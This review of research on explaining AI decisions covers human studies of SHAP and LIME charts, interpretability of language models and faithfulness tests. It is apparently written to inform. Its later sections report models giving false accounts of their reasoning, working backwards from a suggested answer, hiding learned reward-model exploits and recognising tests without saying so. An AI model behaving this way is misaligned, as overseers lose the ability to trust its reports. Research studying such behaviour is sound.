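People may learn more from single-decision explanations when the model has fewer inputs. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested 335 people on models with only five inputs, which predicted the quality of wine, the type of forest in an area or whether a person had a high income. One group saw no explanations. A second saw how strongly each input had supported the model's prediction, and a third saw how much each input had counted for or against it, as in a LIME or SHAP chart.

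In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases. They guessed the model's output, guessed again with the explanation if their group had one, and then learned the answer. They then predicted the model's output for 18 cases with explanations and 18 without. On the cases without explanations, people who had practised with either kind of explanation generally did significantly better than those who had never had one, although the pattern varied between the three datasets.

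This is the best evidence that people can learn something from a series of single-decision explanations. The models had few inputs, and participants had to answer before learning whether they were right. But the researchers excluded 165 people who failed a test of whether they understood the display, so the benefit may not extend to people who find the charts confusing.

When participants could see signed contributions, they appeared to add up the bars on each side, which almost reveals the answer. To find out what they did without the bars, the researchers fitted computer models of several reasoning strategies to each person's answers. In 32 to 65 per cent of sessions, depending on the dataset, people's answers fitted a strategy of recalling each input's influence and adding these up. In the rest, people seemed to attend to only a few inputs, as people who had never seen explanations did.

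Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used their computer models to simulate participants who practised on between 1 and 13 cases. Accuracy without explanations rose at first and then levelled off, which suggests that a loan officer might learn little more from forty explanations than from the first dozen or so. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test on real people. Simulated participants can behave quite differently from human ones. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for people can bypass an explanation and predict the output from prior knowledge of the task.

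Which cases people see may matter as much as how many they see. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested 46 people with technical backgrounds on a neural network that sorted homes into low, medium and high prices. The researchers hid the names of the network's five inputs. Participants studied LIME or SHAP explanations of three homes, one from each price class, and then predicted the network's output for two others, both of which it had misclassified.

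Participants predicted correctly in 20 of 48 attempts with LIME (42 per cent) and 15 of 44 with SHAP (34 per cent). Random guessing among the three classes would give 33 per cent. About three-quarters of the participants said that the explanations didn't give them enough information to make a prediction about a new home. The researchers then added explanations of homes that the network had misclassified and of homes close to the border between classes. Correct predictions rose to 65 per cent with LIME and 52 per cent with SHAP.

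The new explanations probably helped by showing where the network's output changed, which three clear-cut examples can't do. But participants were answering the same questions about the same two homes for the second time, and no group tried again without the extra explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Still, the result suggests one reason Hase and Bansal found so little learning. They gave every group the same 16 cases and chose not to use the available methods for picking a set of explanations that covers as much of a model's behaviour as possible.

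### The illusion of explanatory depth

People who have read several explanations may also think they know the model better than they do. Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated how well they understood everyday devices and natural phenomena, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain them or answer questions about them.

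Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who had seen SHAP explanations. The model was a random forest of 100 trees that used seven facts about a borrower to predict the risk of default. Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests. A cell was red if that fact raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could load more requests or enter an invented borrower and see the prediction. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 did so online on their own.

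The participants then wrote down how they thought the model worked and answered eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall into, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Finally, they saw how many of their answers matched the model. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| Stage | Rating by video call | Rating online |
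|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better. But on average they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, and the people on video calls answered 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, 67 per cent of the online participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding, and the group's average rating fell below its level before the explanations.

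People on video calls became less confident earlier than the online group did, when they had to describe the model. They had spent about ten minutes exploring the explanations, compared with four minutes for the online group, and they took longer over their descriptions. Chromik and colleagues suggest that trying to explain a model corrects overconfidence only in people willing to put in the effort.

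Six of the participants thought aloud while they worked. They noticed that the inputs interacted but often misjudged how much this mattered. For example, one concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another fact about the borrowers also affected the risk. Others assumed that a given fact would always raise the risk or always lower it, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

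Everyone who answered the eight questions had already seen SHAP explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations taught them. It also had no group that saw a whole transparent model. People in such a group might have been just as overconfident, since psychologists have found the same illusion of understanding with bicycles, whose working parts are in plain view.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

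*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* measured how much people overestimated what they knew. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* examines one way this can happen, which is that people draw conclusions an explanation doesn't support. The 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw four displays about models that predicted a person's risk of disease:

- a chart of how important each input was to the model overall
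- a map of how one person's prediction would change with two of the inputs
- a counterfactual
- the whole model, either a decision tree or a logistic regression with all its weights

For each display, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the statements could be judged true or false from the display. For example, the importance chart showed whether glucose was the most important input, but not whether a higher glucose level raised or lowered the risk.

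When the display had enough information to settle a statement, people were right 85 per cent of the time with the map, 68 per cent with the importance chart, 53 per cent with the counterfactual and 50 per cent with the whole model. They did much worse when it didn't. Only 39 per cent realised that they couldn't get the answer from the counterfactual, and by a rough calculation from the published regression, between 20 and 28 per cent realised this with the other three displays. Choosing at random among the three answers would have been right 33 per cent of the time, so people tended to think they could tell the answer from the display when they couldn't, rather than just guessing.

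People still made this mistake when they saw the whole model, and they found that display one of the hardest to read. But the statements were different for each display, so some may have been harder than others. For the whole model, "impossible to infer" was counted as the right answer to a statement about the combined impact of the model's inputs. That scoring is debatable, because a person who has every weight or branch can often work out the combined impact.

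The confidence ratings are worrying for both kinds of disclosure. On statements that people could judge from the display, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. On the other statements, people who wrongly thought they had found an answer were more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell. This reversal was statistically significant for the importance chart and the whole model.

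Three of the same researchers later tested whether people could learn to recognise the limits of an explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, 316 people saw either SHAP values or graphs of how one applicant's credit score would change with each input. Among those who had only the explanation and a short note about it, the SHAP group recognised 28.7 per cent of the questions their explanation couldn't answer, and the graph group recognised 16.4 per cent. One such question was whether raising a certain input would also raise other applicants' scores.

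Other participants first practised with a chatbot that told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question, and why. In a later test without the chatbot, they recognised 49.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions about SHAP values and 34.3 per cent of those about the graphs. A third group's chatbot also gave a different explanation that did answer the question, and this group recognised 65.7 and 60.6 per cent. These people also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they hadn't just learned to say "cannot tell" more often.

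The researchers also used a language model to sort the questions that participants asked the chatbots. By their count, the single-decision explanation on the screen couldn't answer 77.5 per cent of them. Participants had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, so some may have asked about things they didn't much want to know.

Giving people more explanations without pointing out these limits worked less well. In interviews with nine other people, the researchers showed three kinds of explanation side by side, which together contained the answers to all the questions about one applicant. Interviewees often picked a favourite and used the others to confirm what they already thought. One was studying SHAP values for a single applicant when a chatbot without the warnings brought up the ranking of inputs for the whole model. The two rankings differed, which can happen because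 one describes a single decision and the other describes all of them. The interviewee didn't know this and found the difference "very confusing".

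## Language models, whose weights cannot be read directly

Suppose the invented bank replaced its formula with a language model, a neural network that reads text and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The bank could publish the model's weights, as many developers do, and the refused applicant could download every number used in the refusal. But Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 32 billion weights. Reading them all at one per second, without stopping, would take about 1,000 years.

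Publishing a language model's weights does not make it transparent, because even someone who could read them all would learn little. Most of the weights connect two unnamed quantities inside the network, whereas each weight in the loan formula belongs to a named fact, such as missed payments. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes raw weights as perfectly faithful, because they are the model, but hardly any use to a person who wants to predict its outputs.

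Published weights are still useful to people with technical skills and enough computing power, who can run the model on invented cases, record its internal activity and switch parts of it off. Running cases doesn't require the weights, but examining the internal activity does. A layperson can learn from that activity only after someone has found parts of the model with a recognisable meaning, worked out how they combine, and checked this account against the model's behaviour. Merry and colleagues would require the same of any model before calling it explainable.

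### Tracing the features behind one output

Neurons, the units in a network's layers, are hard to name because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic got round this by training a second network to imitate the model's layers of neurons. Its units are called features, and the training penalises it for using many of them at once. As a result, a feature often responds to one recognisable thing, and researchers choose its name by reading texts that activate it.

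For a given prompt, a program then draws a graph with an arrow from each active feature to the features and outputs it affected:

strength of arrow = activity of the first feature × weight connecting it to the second

The arrows into a feature work like the bank's list of contributions, where income added 3 × 2 = 6 points to the score. The arrows add up to the feature's activity if the total passes a threshold.

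*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

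The researchers also described to the model a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and it suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned the condition. When they suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of the other diagnosis it had represented internally.

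These diagrams are much simpler than the graphs behind them. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The program removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, which loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows still remain. Researchers then group similar features by hand and give each group a rough label. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface in which another model writes the labels, such as "identifying JSON syntax". Either way, readers depend on a person's or a model's summary of what each feature means.

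The method also covers only part of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. In a test on a smaller model, the imitation chose the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts. When tracing a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms so that the outputs match exactly, but the imitation may still compute them differently from the original. The original method also didn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread has since added part of that explanation.

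A trace therefore explains only one decision, although it comes from inside the model. The researchers had to draw a new graph for a prompt about Oakland, and it had the same structure, with California in place of Texas. A reader who saw only the Dallas graph could guess that the model handles other cities the same way, but the guess would rest on an assumption about the model. The refused applicant also relied on an assumption about the model when dividing the contributions to find the weights.

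Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the connections between features for all prompts at once, which would be closer to a whole-model explanation. These connections were often harder to interpret than the graph for one prompt, because many of them don't matter in practice. Still, the researchers used them to work out how the model adds small numbers.

### Training a model with very few connections

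Researchers can instead build a language model that is easier to read from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to be zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the model. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to follow.

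The researchers then set 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that could perform it well. They fixed every other part at its average activity so that it could no longer respond to the input. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

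One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A patient reader could follow this circuit, much as they could the loan formula.

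Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average and that a stray bracket in a comment would raise it. Both changes made the model choose the wrong ending, and the long list also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence of understanding, because the researchers used what they knew about how the circuit works to predict errors on new inputs. But they were experts who spent about a day on each circuit, and they chose three circuits that looked simple.

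A circuit explains more than one output because it applies to every input in its task, but it doesn't explain the whole model. The quotation-mark circuit, for example, doesn't show how the model handles the rest of Python. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. Someone would still have to combine these explanations into an account of what the model does.

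The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best models. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translator between the two at each layer. In early tests, changing a feature in the sparse model had the expected effect on the ordinary one. This would make the sparse model a kind of surrogate, and readers would again need to know where it behaves differently from the original.

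### Whether ordinary neurons are readable after all

Some researchers now argue that ordinary models don't need to be untangled first. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

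Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a book of the Bible. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

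If these findings hold up, published weights will be much more useful, since researchers could study the model itself rather than an imitation of it. But a list of what each neuron does would be far too long to read, and the reader would still have to learn how the neurons work together.

### Testing the model's own justification

A language model can also justify its answer in words, which people can read without special training or access to the model's internals. Chen and colleagues proposed applying the counterfactual simulation test to these justifications to see whether they help people predict the model. They call this counterfactual simulatability.

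For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and don't commonly eat pork. The explanation is sensible, but it would mislead a reader into expecting GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there. When the researchers asked whether it is, GPT-4 answered no.

To run the test at scale, the researchers had language models write several related questions for each explanation. Readers decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. The score is

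precision = (1 / |C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

C* is the set of related questions for which the reader could infer an answer, and |C*| is the number of questions in it. For each question x′, h(x′) is the reader's inferred answer and o(x′) is the model's answer. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If a reader can infer answers to six out of ten questions and five of those match the model's, the precision is 5/6, or 83 per cent.

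The four unanswered questions don't lower the score, so an explanation could be very precise and contain almost no information. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is higher when readers can answer more varied questions. Precision and generality were unrelated.

### When people are the readers

People served as the readers for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4. It did not clearly differ between reasoning written before the answer and justifications written afterwards. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02), so training a model to give explanations that people like might not make the model easier to predict.

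These scores don't show how much people learned from the explanations. The models answered about 76 per cent of the original questions correctly, so a reader who knew the facts might have predicted many of the answers without using the explanation.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to related questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. By a rough calculation, a gain this small could be due to chance, and people may have improved just by considering the question again. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. In the experiment by Chromik and colleagues, people who read SHAP charts also overestimated how well they understood a model.

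Participants did best when the explanation stated a rule that clearly covered the new question. Some explanations misled them. One participant read an explanation that described mail carriers' work as less dangerous than some other jobs, and took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. The participant then changed a correct prediction of GPT-4's answer to a wrong one.

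No experiment seems to have given some people a trace or a circuit and others a written justification, then tested both groups on the same new questions about a language model. Hong and Roth's participants saw nothing from inside GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has not published, so it is unknown whether seeing inside a language model would have helped them more.

### When other models are the readers

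Hong and Roth also had two language models take the reader's role, and explanations helped the models far more than they helped people. Average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one. The models could decline to infer an answer, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's prediction matched the person's only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Chen and colleagues had found GPT-4 a better substitute for people, since it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but its task was to judge what an explanation implied.

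The largest recent test used no human readers at all. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign, and to explain them. Five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted each model's answer for a similar case that differed in at most two facts. They did this with and without the explanation, and the researchers calculated

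normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers' accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement. Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with normalised gains between 11 and 37 per cent. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five readers predicted the wrong answer.

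In one such case, GPT-5.2 was asked to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model explains its own answers better than another model could. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

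| Models explained | Normalised gain with their own explanations | With another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 per cent | 31.2 per cent |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 per cent | 33.2 per cent |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 per cent | 31.7 per cent |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 per cent | 28.0 per cent |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 per cent | 30.2 per cent |

The models' own explanations were better than outsiders' in every model family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But outsiders' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a sensible reason for the answer, regardless of who wrote it.

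Some errors in tests like this come from variation in the model's answers rather than from the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers, and different explanations, when asked the same question twice. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a reader who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have a normalised gain of only 77.8 per cent. The real readers reached 35.6 per cent, so most of their shortfall from 100 per cent had other causes.

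These tests also work best when the answer is a choice between a few options. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends them to longer outputs, such as news summaries. If a model's explanation is that a summary should include the key event, a reader can infer that its summary of an article about the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but can't predict the wording.

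### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

Even if people can predict a model from its explanation, the explanation may not describe how the model works. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Their trace of its computation instead showed two parallel processes. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

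The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add. Its explanation was false, but a reader who believed it would still predict the right answer to this sum and every other sum the model gets right, so such an explanation could get a perfect score for precision.

A false account does more harm when it hides what the answer depended on. In another example, the researchers gave the model a maths problem and a suggested answer. The model wrote out steps leading to whatever answer they suggested, and the trace showed it working backwards from the suggestion. Anyone who trusted those steps would expect the model to give the same answer without the suggestion.

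*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds similar problems on ordinary questions with no planted hints. For example, a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time, which is a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Models trained to reason at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier studies that cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. The reasoning's faithfulness depended on the task as well as the model.

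Looking inside a language model can reveal things it leaves out of its written reasons. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and had penalised it for mentioning those biases. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for these biases was active in all 100 of the short dialogues they tried. This revealed a fact about the model's general behaviour that it had learned not to disclose.

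Newer tools present such findings in plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. Closer reconstructions earned a higher reward. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method uncovered cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. The descriptions are easy to read, but the training doesn't directly reward them for being true.

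Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. The team now focuses more on catching unwanted behaviour as it happens and finding its cause.

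## An experiment that would answer the question

No published experiment seems to have shown some people all of a readable model and others only explanations of the same model's decisions, then tested how well each group could predict the model's decisions. *Outcome-Explorer* came close by showing the same model either as a diagram or through SHAP charts, but it had only 18 participants and mainly measured how many wasted changes participants made.

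Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, compared whole-model and single-decision explanations for a linear model that recommended computer-science papers. The whole-model explanation listed the 80 terms most related to a person's feed. The single-decision explanation listed two to four terms that had led the system to recommend a particular paper. In an exploratory experiment, 15 researchers tried each kind in turn and another 15 had both at once. Those with both were more confident that they could explain how the recommendations should change, but the difference wasn't significant after a correction for the number of tests. Participants didn't have to predict what the system would recommend, and there was no comparison group without explanations.

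Tests on people are rare in this field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found such tests in 128 papers, or 0.70 per cent of the papers on explainable AI published over a decade. Many of the 128 only asked people whether they thought something was explainable.

### Four displays of the same model

A better experiment could use a loan formula like the invented bank's, so that everyone works with the same model and decisions. Participants learn that an applicant's score is the sum of the points for each fact about them, and that the pass mark is 5. They then practise on 20 past applicants, guessing each score before the screen reveals it. The researchers assign each person at random to one of four displays.

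| Display | What people see besides the applicant's facts |
|---|---|
| Outputs alone | The score and decision, after each guess |
| Single-decision explanation | The same, plus a list of contributions and one counterfactual |
| Whole model | The score and decision, plus the formula, which stays on the screen |
| Both | All of the above |

Twenty applicants are probably enough practice. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the group with fully correct highlighting was predicting better than chance by the seventh of 20 practice cases.

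All four groups know that the score is a weighted sum, so in principle each has enough information to work out every weight. People with only the outputs could solve a set of equations, people with the contributions could divide, and people with the formula only have to read it. Any gap between the groups therefore shows how much work a display saves. The theory of Günther and colleagues depends on this kind of background knowledge, but real customers seldom know what form a model takes. Giving participants that knowledge favours single-decision explanations, so if people still did better with the whole model, the result would be hard to dismiss.

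Nobody can enter invented applicants and see their scores, because that feature helped people in the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues and would confound the comparison here.

### Three facts or twelve

Half of each group has a formula that uses three facts, and the other half has one that uses twelve. To make the halves comparable, the researchers can follow Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues by showing everyone all twelve facts about each applicant, giving the three shared facts the same weights in both formulas, and using mostly applicants who get the same score from both.

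If this matching makes the other nine facts cancel out for every applicant, people with the longer formula can ignore them and still be right. So a few of the practice applicants, and the applicants in a quarter of the test questions, should have scores that depend on those nine facts. Those test questions would count only in comparisons between displays of the same formula.

### The test

After the practice, the researchers remove the explanations and the formula, and everyone answers 24 questions about new applicants. Twelve are about a single case, such as "The bank refused this applicant with a score of 3. Would one fewer missed payment have changed the decision?" The other twelve are about the model as a whole, such as which of two applicants scores higher, or whether raising "Fact A" would help everyone or only some people. Fact A is years in the job, with its name hidden so that people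 can't answer from common sense. The researchers score the two sets separately. Accepted and refused applicants should be equally common, as they were in *Rules or Weights?*.

In a second part of the test, people can look things up, as they normally would. Each participant plays a refused applicant and receives the refusal in their group's format. They then answer six questions about their own case and six about other people's, with this material and a calculator in front of them. Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for this situation. The questions have to involve changes that aren't in the counterfactual, or people could copy the answer from it.

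*Explanation Navigator* let participants answer "cannot tell from this explanation". That worked because everyone with the same explanation had the same answer key. In this experiment, whether someone can tell depends on their display, so it is simpler to have people choose an answer and then mark whether they guessed. The researchers can count the wrong answers that people did not mark as guesses.

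Next, people review twelve decisions and flag any that look like mistakes. One decision could be about an applicant with an income of £120,000, six missed payments and a zero for Fact A. The three-fact formula gives 24 − 18 + 0 = 6 and grants the loan, because a high enough income makes up for any number of missed payments. The unusual cases should appear at random points, whereas the two unusual flats in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues always came last. A final question could follow the format of *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, in which people choose the range where they think the model makes a large error from six options.

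Participants rate their understanding before the test and again after seeing their results. A computer records how long they spend on each part. The researchers shouldn't force everyone to take the same time, because if a formula makes people study for longer, the extra time is part of its effect and also a drawback.

A week later, the same people take another test without the material. It could begin with the two recall tasks from *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025). People in that study said aloud which features they remembered as relevant, then moved each of ten features left or right on a screen to show whether it lowered or raised the estimated risk. The two tasks separately test whether people remember that a feature mattered and whether they remember its direction. The loan participants would then answer twelve new questions. People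 who found their display confusing may be less likely to come back, so the researchers should also compare how many drop out of each group.

### Why a real black box is also needed

The explanations in this same-model study are exact because they break down a simple sum, so the study can't test Rudin's complaint that explanations of black boxes are sometimes wrong. It also can't show how much people learn when a model is too complicated to print.

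A two-model study would need a real black box, such as a random forest, and a readable model that is about equally accurate on the same data. Such pairs exist. The random forest and the linear model that Bell and colleagues used to predict students' results were both right 87 per cent of the time. The study would have five groups:

- the black box, with outputs alone
- the black box, with single-decision explanations
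- the readable model, with outputs alone
- the readable model, with single-decision explanations
- the readable model, shown in full

An organisation choosing between an explained black box and a published formula would want to compare people given the explained black box with people shown the whole readable model. Including the group given single-decision explanations of the readable model separates the effect of changing the model from the effect of showing all of it. Suppose people average 6 correct answers with the explained black box, 7 with single-decision explanations of the readable model and 8.5 with the whole readable model. Changing the model then accounts for 1 of the 2.5 extra correct answers, and showing all of it accounts for the other 1.5.

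Choosing the questions is harder than in the same-model study. The fairest questions have the same correct answer under both models, but these are the cases where the black box behaves like a simple model, so they make the black box look easier to understand than it is. The study should also include questions about a random sample of the black box's ordinary cases. Rong and colleagues recommend checking that explanations are faithful before testing them on people. If the researchers recorded whether each question's explanation was faithful, they could see whether people made more mistakes when it wasn't.

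The same-model study could show that a display caused a difference in understanding, but only for models simple enough to print. The two-model study could show which package informs people better, though the answer might change with another pair of models. In *Rules or Weights?*, the best format depended on the dataset, so both studies should use at least two datasets.

### Fixing the plan in advance

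Rong and colleagues advise researchers to register their plan, including their hypotheses, measures, number of participants and rules for excluding people, before collecting data. This matters a great deal here because the experiment allows so many comparisons. Four displays make six pairs, and with two formulas and six measures there are 72 possible comparisons. If the displays made no difference, on average three or four of these would still look significant at the 5 per cent level. The plan should name the comparison between the whole model and single-decision explanations as the main one, and treat most of the others as exploratory.

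The participants should be people who might apply for a loan. Rong and colleagues warn against testing explanations for bank customers only on computer science students, who may already know how such explanations work. The researchers can check that people understand the general instructions before assigning them to a display, as Baer and colleagues did, but should keep everyone in the study after that. Excluding people who fail a test about their display, as *CoAX* did, would remove the most confused people from the group with the most confusing display and make that display look better than it is.

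Participants should also earn more for correct answers, or the researchers won't know whether people shown twelve weights were overloaded or didn't try. Cheng and colleagues paid $2 plus a bonus of up to $3. A pilot would show whether the questions are too easy, since the researchers can't compare two displays if nearly everyone scores 12.

### How many people

The number of participants depends on how much scores vary within a group. Cheng and colleagues had about 40 people in each group and reported a standard error of 0.45 questions for the difference between a group and the control. The usual formula is

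standard error of a difference = s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average, and n is the number of people in each group. This gives s = 0.45 / √(2/40), or about 2 questions out of 12.

The number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of size d (called 80 per cent power). For a difference of one question, n = 2 × 7.84 × 4 / 1, which rounds up to 63. Halving the difference quadruples the number, to about 250.

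| Aim | People per group | People in all eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference of one question | 63 | 504 |
| Detect a difference of half a question | 251 | 2,008 |
| Detect that the whole model's advantage is one question smaller with twelve facts than with three | 126 | 1,008 |
| Show that two displays are within half a question of each other | about 275 | 2,200 |

The third aim requires twice as many people as the first because it compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty. That comparison directly tests whether a longer formula cancels out the benefit of transparency.

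These figures could be too low. Baer and colleagues planned their experiment with a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points, or about 2.1 questions out of 12. In the group with fully correct highlighting, it was 23.7 points, or about 2.8 questions, because the scores fell into a high and a low cluster. With that much spread, detecting a one-question difference would take 127 people per group instead of 63. A formula might divide people in the same way, so the researchers should measure the spread in their pilot and report both the average scores and how many people did well.

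Recruiting more participants also can't make up for poorly chosen questions. The analysis in *Explanation Navigator* allowed for differences between questions as well as between people, which makes a few odd questions less likely to determine the result.

A same-model study with 275 people per group is affordable. *Explanation Navigator* paid participants $24.40 an hour. At that rate, a 45-minute session for 2,200 people would cost about $40,000, not including recruitment fees and the retest.

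### Showing that two displays are equally good

Some people in this debate claim that two kinds of disclosure work equally well, but a non-significant difference can't establish that. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that such a result means only that the data wouldn't be surprising if there were no difference. The study may have been too small to detect one.

In an equivalence test, researchers choose beforehand the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether they can rule out a difference that large in either direction. They run two tests at the 5 per cent level, one for each direction. Both succeed if the 90 per cent confidence interval around the observed difference lies entirely within the limits set by that smallest difference.

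Suppose the limits are half a question either way, and people with the whole model score 0.1 questions higher on average than people with single-decision explanations. The 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −1.0 to 1.2 with 20 people in each group, and from about −0.2 to 0.4 with 275. The difference is not significant in either study, but only the larger study supports the claim that the displays are equally good, because its whole interval lies within the limits. The smaller study's interval leaves room for a sizeable advantage for either display.

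The number of people needed per group comes from a similar formula:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × s² / limit²

It assumes that the true difference is zero. With a limit of one question, about 70 people per group would be enough.

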